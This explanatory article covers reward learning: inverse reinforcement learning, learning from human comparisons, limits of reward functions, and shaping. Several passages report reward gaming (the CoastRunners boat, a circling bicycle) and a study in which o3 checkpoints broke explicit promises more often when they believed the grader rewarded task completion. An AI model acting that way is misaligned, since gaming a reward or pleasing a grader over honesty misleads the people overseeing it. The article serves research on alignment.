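# Reward learning: inferring what people want from their feedback, and measuring how close the learned reward is

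## What reward learning is and why it is proposed for alignment

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an objective from human data. The methods take what people do, or which of two outcomes they prefer, and search for a numerical objective that would explain those choices. Engineers can then train an AI system to score well on it. A programmer can write down an objective for chess, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for any other position, but nobody knows how to do the same for a good summary, a considerate driver or a well-kept house. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, reward learning is one proposed way to obtain objectives that nobody can write correctly by hand.

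### States, actions and rewards

Reward learning takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this setting in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. A kitchen table can serve as an example to illustrate the parts of this process.

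The table has two *states*, dirty and clean. A robot next to it has three *actions*: wipe, wait and spill. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Wiping a dirty table cleans it with probability 0.8, spilling always leaves the table dirty, and a clean table stays clean if the robot wipes it or waits. A *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to each step, which is a combination of state, action and next state. Suppose the owner's intentions amount to one point for every step that ends with a clean table and zero for any other step. This is the *true reward*, the reward function that would express what the person intends. Theorists assume for their analysis that it exists.

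A *policy* is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the *return* of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the *discount* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a dirty table at the start, a robot that wipes until the table is clean and then waits has an expected return of 9.76. A robot that tosses a coin at each step between wiping and waiting gets there more slowly and has an expected return of 8.70. The difference, 1.06, is the coin-tosser's *regret*: the true reward that an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one.

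### Why hand-written rewards fail

A programmer who can't read the owner's mind might try to express the same wish as "one point each time a dirty table becomes clean." Under this rule, cleaning the table once and leaving it alone has an expected return of 0.98, while alternately wiping and spilling forever has an expected return of 4.65. A competent learner will therefore find the spilling policy. Measured by the true reward, that policy's regret is about 5.1, more than half of the highest return the owner could have had.

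In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to the points for targets, which were meant to guide the agent but changed which policy was best.

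It is natural to reward the steps on the way to a goal, but even a small error in doing so can be ruinous. Benjamin Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate this with a three-state example from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 100 per step, and arrives at an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can move on to a goal worth, for example, 20 points, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages about 0.19 points per step. If the designer of the reward, knowing that the intermediate state leads somewhere good, gives it +1 instead of −1, an agent that stays there collects 1 point per step under the mistaken reward, against about 0.21 for one that keeps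 going to the goal. Its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can reach. The example shows that a nearly right reward can produce very bad behaviour, but it was built to be fragile, so it is little evidence of how often small errors do this much damage.

### Learning from demonstrations

One source of data is behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, posed the problem in the form that most later work has used. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given the dynamics and the agent's optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, teaching machines skills by example and working out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. As Jordan Alexander recounts in The Gradient's *Learning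 from humans* (2018), they thought the reward function was "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's priorities should carry over to a new road even if the habits learned on the old one may be useless there.

For a finite set of states the problem has an exact answer. Label the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state. If the agent keeps doing what the demonstrator does, its expected return from each state is $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

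$$P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V.$$

The inequality requires that, from every state, the demonstrated action leads on average to states at least as good as those any alternative leads to. Many reward functions satisfy this inequality, including the one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring rewards that are small and that make the demonstrated action beat the next best by a wide margin. These preferences make the problem solvable by linear programming, but they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

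Any such method needs a *human model*, an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. An optimal demonstrator only takes actions with the highest $Q^\star(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This rule doesn't allow for mistakes, so if the owner of the kitchen once dawdles in front of a dirty table, the algorithm must conclude that dawdling is as good as wiping.

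A common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a')\big)}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At the dirty table, wiping has a $Q^\star$ of 9.76 and the other two actions have 8.78 each. With $\beta = 1$ the model predicts that the owner wipes 57 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 5$, 98.5 percent. Occasional dawdling now counts as noise, and how often the owner chooses each action indicates how much better one action is than another. Skalse and Abate count a third model as standard, maximal causal entropy, in which the person gives up some reward to keep their behaviour as random as possible. The rationale is that people with limited attention avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

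### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. Few people could steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but most can recognise one. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses people's judgements about behaviour instead. Collecting such judgements was already an old idea, but the group from OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to work with neural networks, using little enough human labour to be affordable.

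Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in its environment and adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a neural network, the *reward model*, predicts. Software cuts the agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows a person pairs of them, and the person marks which is better, or that they are equal, or that they cannot tell. The reward model is meanwhile fitted to all the answers so far. The human model here is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

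$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ what it does. Only the difference between the two totals matters. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 73 percent, a lead of 3 points 95 percent. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

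$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

in which $\mu$ puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person called a tie. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing (0.05 at 95 percent), and the same confidence in the wrong clip costs about 3. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since human raters make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

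On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' real rewards. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

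One negative result matters more for alignment than the backflip. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved bizarrely. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless identical volleys. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed prevented this. The researchers could measure the failure only because Pong has a score, whereas they had to judge the backflip by watching videos.

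Researchers have since extended reward models from games to language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single score. Developers fit this model to comparisons between answers, then train a second language model to score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Newer methods use AI feedback, answers checked by a program, or no separate reward model.

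### The case for reward learning

Training on examples of good behaviour is often simpler than using a reward function. The main argument for using one anyway, made by Joar Skalse in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), is that reward optimisation is the only way of giving goals to an AI system that is "not inherently limited by what we already know how to do". In his chess example, a program that imitates strong players can become strong, and may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best habits. To invent strategies that no human has played, it needs a signal for when it has won and a way to search for wins. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the quantity and quality of human examples limit what imitation can achieve.

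The argument is good for reward optimisation but weaker for reward learning, because the rules of chess already determine who won, so no reward has to be learned. Skalse wrote that language models were mainly automating things people already knew how to do, and expected reward optimisation to regain its importance as developers tried to go further. Much of that renewed importance has come from rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and Yu and colleagues credit large-scale reinforcement learning with the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Learned rewards are needed where the goal is open-ended and only people can judge success, which is also where a wrong reward is hardest to notice.

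For reward learning to give people what they intend in such cases, five premises have to hold.

1. What a person intends can be written as a reward function. A sum of discounted numbers, one per step, is the field's default way of stating a goal, and Skalse himself says it is not self-evidently the right one.
2. Human data determine that reward function closely enough. Several reward functions can fit the same data, so what matters is whether the survivors differ in ways that affect behaviour.
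3. The assumed human model is accurate enough. People discount the future unevenly, dislike risk and make systematic mistakes, and Skalse and Abate do not expect any model to capture all of this.
4. People can check the learned reward before a system optimises it. Skalse and his co-authors wrote in the abstract of *STARC* that it is typically not known when a reward learning algorithm will produce a reward that is safe to optimise.
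5. A system trained on the reward comes to pursue it.

In his research agenda, Skalse tries to replace the first four of these premises with theorems. He wants to know how similar two reward functions must be before optimising one is acceptable by the standard of the other, how to measure the distance between them, and how much true reward is lost as that distance grows. One could then ask whether any given learning algorithm converges to a good enough reward, how much data it needs, and how much error in its model of the human it can tolerate. Skalse wants quantitative guarantees that follow from assumptions other people can inspect, because he thinks purely empirical testing cannot give acceptable assurance for very powerful systems. In early 2025 he thought that a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic within perhaps one to three years, if the work got somewhat more attention.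 *Outer alignment* means giving a system the right objective. The fifth premise belongs to *inner alignment*, which concerns whether the trained system adopts the objective it was given.

### Whether a system adopts the reward it is trained on

Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and more than one goal can produce that behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward function was correct throughout, so better reward learning would not have prevented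 this failure.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how this depends on an agent's training history. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, 96 of them in two stages with a different goal for each stage. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. About 90 percent of the time, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar objects an agent would reach more often. Agents generalised more by shape than by colour, and they still favoured features of the first goal after a second stage in which those features earned no reward. Brown and Young think the result matters because developers also train today's leading language models in several stages. But their agents were small image-processing networks in eight-by-eight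 mazes, and whether the same regularities hold in language models remains open.

Alex Turner made a more general objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, a class that includes the algorithm most often used with language-model rewards. In these methods, the algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computation led to the reward. The network need not represent reward, let alone aim for it. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and argued that training would not generally produce one. According to a later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has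 since come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer.

There is now some evidence that models attend to whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it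 could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time after training on those in which it rewards honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

The upward trend appeared on some coding and alignment tasks and varied in strength between them, and the models tested were not the ones OpenAI released. The result also does not directly contradict Turner. Højmark and colleagues measured how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, and they say their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Either would be a problem for reward learning. A model that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as one that shares the developers'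 intentions, so training cannot penalise it, and making the learned reward more accurate would not separate the two. They would behave differently when the grader is absent or mistaken.

Skalse concedes that his agenda does not help with inner alignment, except perhaps by suggesting what kinds of circuits to look for inside trained networks, and that inner alignment may turn out to be the bigger of the two problems. He also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper that gave inner alignment its name. Researchers can use a theorem about reward functions to work out how much a person loses if a system maximises the learned reward instead of the true one. Such a theorem doesn't cover the agent that ran past the coin, because that agent was maximising neither reward.

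## Whether a person's intentions can be written as a reward function

A method for learning a person's reward function can succeed only if some reward function expresses what the person wants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences make the conjecture true, starting from a theorem about choices between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

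### From preferences to a sum of rewards

In this setting the outcomes are trajectories, and a *lottery* gives each trajectory a probability. Every policy produces a lottery, since both the agent's actions and their effects may be random. Write $A \succeq B$ if a person likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ for a gamble that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $C$. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are:

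- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both if the person is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- *Independence*: $A \succeq B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

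A person whose preferences satisfy all four has a utility $u$ for each trajectory, and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Suppose the owner of the kitchen table would rather have it clean by lunch than by dinner, and by dinner than never. If a 70 percent chance of "lunch" and a 30 percent chance of "never" is just as good to them as "dinner" for certain, then "dinner" has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where "never" is 0 and "lunch" is 1.

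A utility for whole trajectories is not yet a reward function, because it can depend on any combination of steps. Bowling and colleagues proved that one more axiom closes the gap. Let $t \cdot A$ be lottery $A$ with the step $t$ put in front of it. For each step there must be a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

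If past events can shrink the difference in utility $u$ between two futures but never reverse it, then $u(t \cdot \xi) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(\xi)$ for every finite trajectory $\xi$. Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum of per-step rewards. The discount can still vary from step to step, so using the usual constant $\gamma$ requires a further assumption.

The fifth axiom is much easier to violate than the first four. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of someone who would rather have 5 points for certain than a 50 percent chance of 11. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this, since utility can rise more slowly than points do. But the value of another point then depends on how many the agent already has, which a single step doesn't record. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, no per-step reward function represents this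 caution about the total. They found the same for instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

### A task that no reward function expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the current step. It defines tasks in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it finds tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

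A cleaning robot can illustrate it. The robot alternates between the kitchen and the bathroom, starting in the kitchen, and has a red cloth and a blue cloth. For hygiene, the owner wants it to use a different cloth in each room but doesn't care which goes where. Let $x_i$ be the reward for using cloth $i$ in the kitchen and $y_j$ the reward for using cloth $j$ in the bathroom. The return is then

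$$J_{ij} = \frac{x_i + \gamma y_j}{1 - \gamma^2},$$

and therefore $J_{\text{red,blue}} + J_{\text{blue,red}} = J_{\text{red,red}} + J_{\text{blue,blue}}$. If both hygienic policies had higher returns than both unhygienic ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can achieve that. The owner's wish breaks the fifth axiom, because using red in the kitchen makes blue the better choice for the bathroom and using blue makes red better.

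Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the policies in a set differed more from one another. The counterexample is therefore not an isolated case, although random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people ask for.

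The standard reply is to add information to the state. If the state records which cloth the robot used last, a reward of 1 for switching cloths works. Bowling and colleagues point out that this approach always works in principle. If the state contains the whole history $h$, the reward for a step can be the rise in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and this requires only the first four axioms. But the number of states grows quickly. Remembering the last ten cloths turns the robot's 2 states into 2,048. With a complete history, no state ever occurs twice, so learning depends on how well the learner generalises. Someone also has to decide what the state should record before learning what the person cares about.

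In a weaker sense, reward functions can express almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. They set this sense aside because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so a reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Also, a designer who could write the 1-or-0 reward would already know the best policy and could have the agent imitate it.

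### Other ways to write an objective

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. One of them is linear temporal logic, in which a formula built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" is true or false of a trajectory. A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true.

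Skalse gives two examples that show why neither temporal logic nor reward functions can replace the other. Temporal logic can express "press the button a finite number of times", but reward functions cannot. If an agent presses the button with a fixed probability at every step, any probability above zero leads to infinitely many presses. The score must therefore drop from 1 to 0 as soon as the probability rises above zero, whereas the expected return under a reward function changes smoothly. Conversely, a reward function can easily express that button A is better than B and B better than C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but a formula that is only true or false cannot rank three buttons because it has only two values.

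Other formalisms use several reward functions at once. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as much money as possible while keeping accidents to at most 1 in 1,000 trips. Plan A saves 1 dollar per trip with exactly that risk, plan B saves 5 dollars with twice the risk, and plan C saves nothing and has no accidents. A is the best plan under the company's rule. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum, a result they compare to John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up the utilities of different people. For the taxis, a weighted sum means putting a price on each accident. B beats A if the price is below 4,000 dollars, and C beats A if it is above 1,000 dollars, so no price makes A the best of the three.

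It is debatable whether this is a defect of reward functions or of the rule. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can violate independence, and the taxi company's limit does. The company prefers A to B. But suppose it tosses a coin for each trip to choose between one of these plans and the accident-free plan C. It now prefers the toss with B, which keeps the average risk within the limit and saves 2.50 dollars, to the toss with A, which saves 0.50 dollars. If mixing a forbidden plan with a safe one makes it acceptable, the company probably has the wrong rule. Subramani and colleagues raise the same doubt more generally. Where only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that a utility function cannot represent must violate independence or continuity, so they wonder how much there is to gain from the most expressive formalisms.

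Subramani and colleagues also suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is practical to optimise in general. One of them scores a policy by an arbitrary function of several expected returns. It can express any numerical scoring of lotteries, but covering all of them requires a separate reward function for every possible step, which means 12 for the kitchen table and 10 million for an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. They note that many existing reward learning methods assume a Markov reward.

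### Preferences that change

A reward function represents one fixed set of preferences, but a person's preferences can change. The owner who wants a clear kitchen table in March may want it covered in paint and paper by September. If the change depends on something the robot can observe, such as whether children are at home, the state can include it and a single reward function can cover both cases. If the owner has simply changed their mind, they assign different utilities to the same trajectories in March and September. The axioms apply to one set of preferences and don't determine how to combine two.

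In practice, the learned reward depends on how many answers happen to come from before and after the change of mind. If the owner gave 70 answers in favour of a clear table before changing their mind and 30 against it since, the learned reward favours a clear table. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a person's answers but that the learner does not receive, and gives the date as one example. Developers can discard old answers or give the reward model the date, but either leaves less data for each period.

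This is harder when the system can influence people. If the robot earns a point whenever the owner gets what they currently prefer, it can earn that point by persuading the owner to like a dirty table. Preventing this requires judging which changes of mind are legitimate, and comparisons between clips of behaviour do not show which ones are. Skalse lists changing preferences as an open problem, including whether standard methods infer anything sensible from a person whose preferences change.

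### Preferences that conflict within a person

Sometimes a person cannot say which of two outcomes is better, such as a fast drive that is a little risky and a slow one that is very safe. A passenger who was indifferent between them would choose the fast drive if it became a minute faster, but one who is torn may still be unable to choose. Such a person's preferences are incomplete, so assigning a single number to each trajectory cannot represent them.

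In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers commonly blame such cases on the labeller's irrationality and discard the answers. The paper's method instead adds a fourth option, "incomparable", to the two preferences and the tie, and learns several rewards at once. If the objectives are speed and safety, drives that score (3, 1) and (1, 3) are incomparable, and a drive that scores (3, 3) is better than both.

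The method requires the designer to know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues also proved that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so fitting it can get stuck in a wrong solution. This matters less for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their weights anyway. A bigger problem is that there is usually no best policy, only a set of policies none of which is better than another in every respect. Somebody must still choose one, which means making the trade-off that the labeller could not.

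### Labels from people who disagree

Reward models for language models usually learn from the pooled answers of many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what happens when these people have different preferences and the model doesn't know who gave which answer. If labellers compare all pairs of options equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to unlimited data ranks the options by their *Borda count*,

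$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, with one half for an option against itself. Borda counting is an old voting rule that rewards an option for doing well on average against all the others.

Suppose 100 people judge three answers to a medical question: a direct one, a cautious one and a refusal. Sixty of them rank the answers direct, cautious, refusal. The other forty rank them cautious, refusal, direct.

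| Answer | Preferred to direct | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −1.24 |

The cautious answer gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of people prefer the direct one. The fitted model wrongly predicts that 58 percent prefer the cautious answer, and more data would not correct this. One known defect of Borda counting, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), is that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

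One can defend the result as a compromise, since nobody ranks the cautious answer last. Its dependence on the refusal is harder to defend. Nobody ranks the refusal first, yet if the developers leave it out of the comparisons, the direct answer wins 60 to 40. The rule also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the sixty who prefer the direct answer falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the direct answer comes first. Real training matches this vote only approximately, because voters choose from a short, fixed list, while a language model has a vast number of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

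Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 percent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But 80 percent of users still prefer answers that don't mention the grants, so the reward model learns to favor leaving them out. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context affects every option in the same way, like random noise. They acknowledge that weighting preferences by intensity risks catering to whoever has the most extreme ones.

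Their remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, so that disagreement widens the distribution. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The two distributional models did slightly worse, at 31 and 32 percent, when each answer was scored by the average of its distribution. When each answer was scored near the bottom of its distribution, the rates fell to 20 and 13 percent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent for the first model and stayed at 66 percent for the second. The improvement came from scoring answers pessimistically, and although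 a distribution shows that people or criteria disagree, somebody still has to decide whose low scores should count.

### Treating the reward as an approximation

The remaining reply is that a reward function need not be perfect. This requires no new methods, but it does require some idea of how bad the approximation can be. In the taxi example, pricing an accident at 3,000 dollars makes the accident-free plan C the best of the three, and the company loses only a dollar per trip. Pricing it at 2,000 dollars makes plan B the best, with twice the accidents the company allows. Both prices are attempts to approximate the same rule, and an error in the learned price could switch the choice between the two plans.

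Skalse lists as an open question whether every goal with several objectives has a single reward function that can be optimized with only a limited loss, judged by the goal itself. Without such a limit, a guarantee about regret covers only part of the risk, because regret measures what a person loses according to the true reward, and they can lose more than that if no reward function expresses their intentions exactly.

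## When two reward functions count as the same

Even when a reward function captures a person's wishes perfectly, other reward functions would lead to exactly the same behaviour. A learning algorithm that settles on one of those has not made a mistake that matters. To judge a learned reward, we therefore need to know which differences between reward functions matter, and for what purpose.

### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

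The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the owner of the kitchen table gives 10 points instead of 1 for each step that ends with a clean table, every policy's expected return grows tenfold, so the best policy stays the same.

A less obvious one is *S'-redistribution*, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It moves reward between the possible results of an action. Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

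$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big],$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $S'$. Wiping the dirty table cleans it with probability 0.8, so under the true reward a wipe earns 0.8 points on average. Now change the reward for that one action, so that a wipe earns 4 points if it fails and nothing if it works. The average is still 0.8. The robot can choose whether to wipe but not whether the wipe works, so every policy keeps its expected return. Someone reading the second reward function might well conclude that the owner likes dirty tables. S'-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen. Spilling always leaves the table dirty, so the reward for spilling and ending up with a clean table could be a million.

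*Potential shaping* comes from the common practice of adding small rewards along the way to a goal so that an agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, gives an unsafe example in which a bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right, then a step right and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, which the bicycle can collect forever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's 1998 agent exploited a bonus of this kind by riding in circles, much as the CoastRunners boat did.

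The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent goes back. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position, a step to the right still earns 2 points, but a step to the left now loses 4. Going right and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

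### Why the potentials cancel

The shaping term at step $t$ has the weight $\gamma^t$ in the return. Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, the terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \Big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\Big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so its potential cancels. If the trajectory goes on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. What remains is

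$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The gaps between policies therefore stay the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The derivation doesn't use the dynamics, so the result holds in every environment with the same discount. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

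A shaped reward can look misleading, as in this small example with two states, x and y. The agent freely chooses its next state at every step, and the discount is 0.5. The original reward $R$ is 1 for moving from x to y and 0 for every other transition. The potential is 0 at x and 2 at y.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
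| x to y | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| y to x | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| y to y | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 |

Under the original reward the agent should move at every step, since each return to x lets it earn another point. Under the shaped reward, leaving y costs 2 points and staying costs only 1, so staying looks better. But an agent that stays at y pays again at every step, for a return of −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = −2. An agent that keeps moving gets −2 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − … = −1.33. The same holds for the other policies:

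| Policy | From x, original | From x, shaped | From y, original | From y, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Go to y and stay there | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Go to x and stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
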